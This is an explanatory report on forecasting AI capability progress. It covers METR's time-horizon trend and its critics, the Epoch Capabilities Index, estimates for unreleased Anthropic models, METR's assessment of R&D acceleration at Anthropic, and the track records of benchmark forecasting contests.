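The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data with failed attempts included. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so including them raises the estimated task lengths, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

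The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. If every horizon is too low by the same factor, correcting them moves the line up but keeps its slope. The forecast date still changes, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 106 days at METR's fastest rate and 236 at its slowest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope by making the times for long tasks too short compared with those for easy ones.

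The same proportional increase in human time may also add more difficulty for AI systems at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. A trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes part of that period and may overstate the speed of later progress.

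### Reliability and real work

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a 50% success threshold can't show whether a system is reliable, and that METR's existing tasks would still challenge the best models if the threshold were 80% or 95%. METR publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same at higher thresholds. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

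A larger problem is that the tasks differ from real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself had reported: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's group of human testers too small and unrepresentative to support the conclusions people draw from the graph.

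METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when someone judged the whole piece of work instead of running automated tests. It also compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would often be much faster. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR mostly answers its critics by saying that the horizon supports a narrower claim than the one they attack. A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will do a month of ordinary work still has to work out how the horizon on METR's tasks relates to that work.

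Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data from inside companies. On real work at Google, AI systems reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths he inferred from general benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

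If that ratio stayed the same, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take roughly 450 days if the horizon doubles every 88.6 days and 660 if it doubles every 130.8 days. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than METR's, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two results, with tasks placed at the geometric mean of each range, gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes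 to 16.

This calculation is rough, because the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. If it is approximately right, the 50% and 80% trends have diverged on real research work, although they stayed together on METR's tasks. A system that can work unsupervised would then be much further away than METR's line implies. Another possible explanation is a change in the tasks themselves. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

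### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that the 50% horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a human working week and was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days).

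These results allow a rough test of the trend lines from January. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and Astra came out a little over nine months later. For Astra, the line since 2019 would have predicted about 14 hours, the line since 2023 about 24 hours, and the line since 2024 about 49 hours. If Astra's horizon is taken as a working week of 40 hours, the line since 2024 came closest, even though it was based on the fewest models. A single pair of models is weak evidence, and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of 110 days, the horizon would reach a working month in April 2027.

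Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes poor results on two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it could for all of METR's earlier tasks. The trend line may therefore continue to predict progress on such tasks but be a poor guide to how well models will choose a research direction. Models could improve at judgment too, but two tasks at one date cannot show how quickly.

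### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to keep one scale going while the benchmarks under it saturate and others replace them. Its method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a constant α for how sharply scores rise with capability:

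$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI uses a logistic curve like METR's, but derives difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human working time. It estimates all the values together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, and that α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model at 170 scores 98% and 88%. The improvement is much clearer on the hard benchmark, where the score rises by 38 points rather than 10. Because the first model has scores on both benchmarks, researchers could place the second on the same scale using only its score on the hard one.

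A point on the index has no meaning in terms of work, so a forecaster who predicts a score of 180 still has to find out what a model with that score can do. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Under the rule, these rates imply doubling times of about 130 and 111 days, very close to METR's 130.8 days for models since 2023 and its 110 days from November. Some agreement is to be expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

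Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove a weakness they share. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress and found it in three measures, but warned that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI later gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

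### Costa's audit of the public record

Forecasters want to know why the horizon grows so they can tell when it might stop growing. If its growth depends mainly on training compute, for example, a slowdown in spending on computers would slow it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build a forecast linking training compute to the horizon but concluded that the public data could not support it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe a selection of 62 AI systems, not the whole field.

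Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, have compute estimates, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Even a smooth line through the seven systems with both measures cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods or data, which improved over the same years.

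METR also supplies 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. METR's results all depend on the same tasks and human timings, so an error in either would affect all 52. They therefore provide much less confirmation than 52 results from independent groups would.

Costa then compared METR's old and new horizons for seven models. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. It would have remained one doubling if the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same factor. Dividing the old doubling time for models since 2024, 108.9 days, by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to METR's new figure of 88.6. So the faster rate may come almost entirely from the change of tasks. METR had given a similar explanation in January, when its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35%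 and 57%.

The size of this stretch is uncertain because the estimate uses only seven models, and Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models with results on both scales. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 in January, partly because some older models were no longer publicly available.

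## Estimating models that companies keep to themselves

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Most outsiders had to judge the model from its system card, a document describing the developer's tests of the model. The card included scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An independent analyst used these scores to estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

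### From index points to hours

AECI uses the same method as the public index but mostly different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic combines data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 160 on AECI does not mean the same as 160 on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders can still use AECI to see how quickly Anthropic's models improve on the company's own scale, but they have to trust its choice of tests.

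To look for a change of pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards. The ratio of the two slopes shows how much progress has sped up. For Mythos Preview, the answer depended heavily on where the second line began:

| Second line begins at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
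| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the slope of 67.4 reflects little more than the difference between those two models. The analyst used the larger ratio and assumed that time horizons had sped up by the same factor as index scores. Horizons had been doubling about every three months, and dividing that by 4.28 gives a doubling time of 0.7 months. Two months would then contain about 2.86 doublings. Starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the result is

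$$12 \times 2^{2/0.7} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

Other readings of the same card give much lower figures. With the smaller ratio, 1.86, the calculation gives 28 hours. The analyst also read the two scores off Anthropic's graph and found a gap of about 8 points, which would have taken six months, or about two doublings, at the earlier pace. That gives a horizon of 49 hours. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Applying the analyst's calculation to both ends of that interval gives a range of 36 to about 480 hours.

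The analyst also calculated that if horizons kept doubling every month, they would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The analyst did not expect this and thought that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that much of the new generation's improvement came from larger or better pre-training, which might raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

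### A test with too few hard tasks

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The analyst's estimate of 87 hours is above that interval, but METR's result does not rule it out, because too few of METR's tasks were hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability.

Suppose that Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did. It would complete 73% of 16-hour tasks if its horizon were 55 hours, and 80% if its horizon were 87 hours. Across METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, a difference of seven percentage points is about two tasks, so two lucky successes could move the estimate from 55 hours to 87. METR could be more confident that the horizon was not very short, because a model with a 4-hour horizon would complete only about 25% of 16-hour tasks.

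Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and it completed two. The analyst took this as a sign that the model's horizon was above 40 hours. But a model with only a 25% chance of completing each task would complete at least two about one time in six.

Later results suggest that 87 hours was too high. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out five months after Mythos Preview, reportedly had a horizon of about one working week on the longer tasks that METR introduced in November. This evidence is indirect because Astra comes from another company and METR had changed its tasks.

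### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more information when it studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

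In a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR says it received benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures for training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods. METR also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and forecasts of how a future model would score. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

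METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Some accounts give a different range because METR also tried other ways of analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, these produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

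The estimate of 1.9 is very close to 1.86, the smaller ratio in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic calculated that ratio by starting the second line at Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A cautious reader of the card could therefore have reached nearly the same figure seven months earlier. In April, though, the ratio depended on very few models, and one of them looked like an outlier.

### What a doubled rate means

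Doubling the rate of progress halves the wait for a given improvement, but does not make a model twice as capable. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before October 2025, roughly the earlier pace in the Mythos Preview card. The table shows how long they would take to gain another 30 points at the rates METR considered plausible.

| Pace compared with before | Points a year | Time to gain 30 points |
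|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 24 months |
| 1.3 | 19.5 | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 16 months |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 13 months |
| 2.8 | 42 | 9 months |
| 3 | 45 | 8 months |

The effect on task length would be larger, because each added index point multiplies the time horizon. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year would make the horizon 8 times as long each year, and a gain of 30 points would make it 64 times as long. The rule comes from other models and the public index, so it may not hold on Anthropic's scale.

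The trend line is steeper but may still be straight, so the figure of 1.9 does not show that the pace will keep rising. METR thought there was a significant risk of this because it saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this tentative conclusion.

A single jump can look like a faster rate for a while. If Anthropic's models had kept gaining 15 points a year and Mythos Preview had added 5.8 points once, the total gain for the year to October 2026 would have been 20.8 points, or 1.4 times the old pace. The two explanations diverge with time. After a second year, the single jump would give a total gain of 36 points, while a lasting rate of 1.9 times the old pace would give 57.

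### What access changed

The newest internal models mainly helped METR tell a one-time jump from a lasting change. They raised the estimated speed-up only from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. At 15 points a year, that is a difference of 3 points. The card for Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz dates to six weeks before METR's report, had given a speed-up of at least 1.5. Someone who read Anthropic's cards closely would have had a fairly good idea of the rate.

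Outsiders knew much less about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but outsiders could hardly have checked this because Anthropic keeps its compute figures secret. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this share very uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

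Anthropic had given a different explanation for Mythos Preview in April. It interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify and attributed those improvements to human research done without significant help from AI. The company called this its most direct evidence, but the evidence it was least able to support in public. Both accounts could be right, because METR was describing the pace in October, after researchers had worked with stronger models for several months.

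METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

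In September, Anthropic again stated that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI. This does not strictly contradict METR's later findings. If the pace had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times the old rate. But Anthropic's statement is consistent with a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.97 times, and these would lead to very different forecasts.

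The exact figure also matters because a doubling counts as "dramatic acceleration" under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above a doubling, so others could disagree.

### A possibly slow baseline

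According to Infobae, METR considered that the ratio of 1.9 could be high because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was slow. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, a later pace of 28.5 points would be a speed-up of only 1.4. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the two ratios may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

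The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks with easily checked results, so it may overstate improvement in other work. METR also gave reasons why progress might be underestimated. Further automation of research could speed up progress again, and according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

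Revenue gives outsiders a measure that does not depend on benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to acceleration inside one company. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

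### What employees report

The Indian Express notes that the 12-fold productivity gain Anthropic's employees reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In April, they had reported an average gain of about 4-fold with Mythos Preview. The April figure came from an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. They picked from fixed options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have influenced their answers.

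Even an accurate figure for productivity would not give the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In April, Anthropic estimated that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive for progress to double. Greenblatt calculated that a true 4-fold gain would already speed up progress 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these estimates correspond to

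$$40^{0.19} \approx 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4^{0.40} \approx 1.75$$

With the same exponents, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption and 2.7 times as fast on Greenblatt's. METR's estimate of about 2 lies between them. Even if the October poll were accurate, it would therefore still be unclear whether the pace of progress had doubled.

There are good reasons not to trust the polls fully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. The essay argued that if Anthropic did not find such surveys meaningful, the company should say so or leave them out of its system cards. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording,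 and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR's own research shows how hard these gains are to measure. In an experiment with software developers, METR (2026) found that AI changed the working speed of newly recruited participants by only about 4%, with an interval that included no effect. The true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment. Some developers reported very large gains, but an earlier METR study found that such reports can be quite unreliable. In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier findings.

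Records of work are less subjective than polls, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, 8 times the code would mean 8 times the research. If researchers replaced other work with code because code had become easier to produce, the gain would be smaller. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

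### Weighing the redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish argued that speeding up those developers would worsen the risks that worried METR. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss.

More openness might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves. METR described its "pipeline of information" as "relatively narrow", according to the Indian Express. Much of that information came through two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject.

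Outsiders can learn something from METR's change of mind. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR had reasons for doubt, since research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power. When sceptics change their minds after examining private evidence, that evidence was probably fairly strong. This inference gives less assurance than seeing the evidence, and it depends on METR's judgement and independence. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it needs their cooperation for work of this kind.

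Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, and rapid progress could attract investors. But a doubling would count as dramatic acceleration under its own policy, and its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Readers therefore cannot assume that the company always exaggerates. METR could compare the public version of the August risk report with private information, and the public version gave too low an impression.

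Mowshowitz wants the full report to go to the United States Congress, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's public graph already includes the scores of the newer internal models. To forecast whether the faster pace will last, outsiders would also need to know what is causing it, and McCandlish has defended keeping that information private.

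## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores

METR had too few hard tasks to determine whether 87 hours was too high for Mythos Preview. A forecasting contest avoids this kind of dispute by settling the terms in advance. The organiser names a benchmark, a date and the rules for a valid result, and forecasters assign probabilities to the possible scores. On that date, the organiser marks each forecast against the best published score.

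Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the best score will be below 40%, a 50% chance that it will be below 60%, and a 5% chance that it will be above 75%. Her median is 60% and her 90% interval runs from 40% to 75%. If the result falls at her 41st percentile, she had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so the result would not surprise her much.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition problems without answer choices, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small images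 altered to fool it.

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. These were their combined forecasts for June 2022, with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On both MATH and MMLU, the result was above the forecasters' 90% interval and far out in the tail of their distribution. With four independent questions, a well-calibrated group's 90% intervals would miss two or more results only about 5% of the time.

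The MATH result came from one model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% and appeared on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters also underestimated later progress. They had expected 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025, and the best score in June 2023 was already 69.6%. Steinhardt had been surprised that their 2025 forecast was so high.

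The small prizes may have discouraged careful work. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes to cover all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. To check whether this limit mattered, Steinhardt looked at a forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that had used software without the limit. Even Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score reached in 2022.

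One reader suggested forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A very low first score often means few people have tried the benchmark yet. The contest also asked for the best score by any model, so one research group's success was enough to make a forecast of typical progress far too low.

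### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the scores of June 2023. Those scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better.

In July 2022, the median forecast for MMLU among Hypermind's forecasters was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this was too low, because he calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The forecasters had another month to forecast and could have read his reasoning. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

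For MATH, he had listed possible improvements, including better ways of combining several answers, more mathematical training data and better prompting, and guessed how many percentage points each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was larger, but he judged that he had identified most of its sources. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He also had not considered that a new record-holder might be worse in some respect. The version of GPT-4 that set the record had received only 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

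The contest's rules affected the result almost as much as any of these improvements did. The same GPT-4 paper described a method that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt could not count it because it used training data the rules excluded. A few weeks later GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that runs code, and readers disagreed about whether such a score should count. One reader, who had helped collect human results for the benchmark, argued that many of the problems become far easier if a script can try a thousand options. Another found that the text of Metaculus's question did not ban such tools.

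### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions about many subjects, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and later joined mixed groups and revised their forecasts again. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that FRI gave them an incentive to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

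By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. These include a result on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

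| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models produced all four results, so the table is closer to evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, which they were not, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

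The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed recent news. In the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time their forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks more of the experts than the superforecasters may have known about Minerva. After the later rounds, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his own, but he considered their ranges too narrow. One person who took part in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The other forecasters on that question were therefore partly estimating the score of a model that already existed but was not public.

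The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. They also predicted that at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air as actually was. Assuming that technology moves faster than forecasters think would therefore have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

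Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These two rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

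### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the next year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November and 20 January, each answering as many questions as they liked. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the supplied code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The survey's revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The last column shows the forecast increase as a share of the actual increase.

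| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of increase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. The OSWorld forecast looked more accurate when Epoch AI first wrote up the results, because the best score it knew of then was 66.3%.

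Some of these results are less reliable than they look in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher if someone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Epoch AI counts that as having happened too. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach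 the "high" rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a weapon, and most respondents had not expected that.

This error is milder than the one on Cybench, since the median respondent had considered the outcome quite possible. Deciding the answer also took some judgement, because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later answered "yes" because it thought GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard.

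### Baselines, trends and guesses about publication

Out-of-date starting figures explain part of the errors. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, the forecast would have been 72%, still 10 points too low. The revenue question also used an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' revenue at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure the organisers supplied. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives a forecast of about $22 billion, which would have reduced the error by less than half.

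Even a correct starting figure can mislead forecasters if it comes from an unusual jump. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous best of 2%. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards tended to predict slightly too high a score. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

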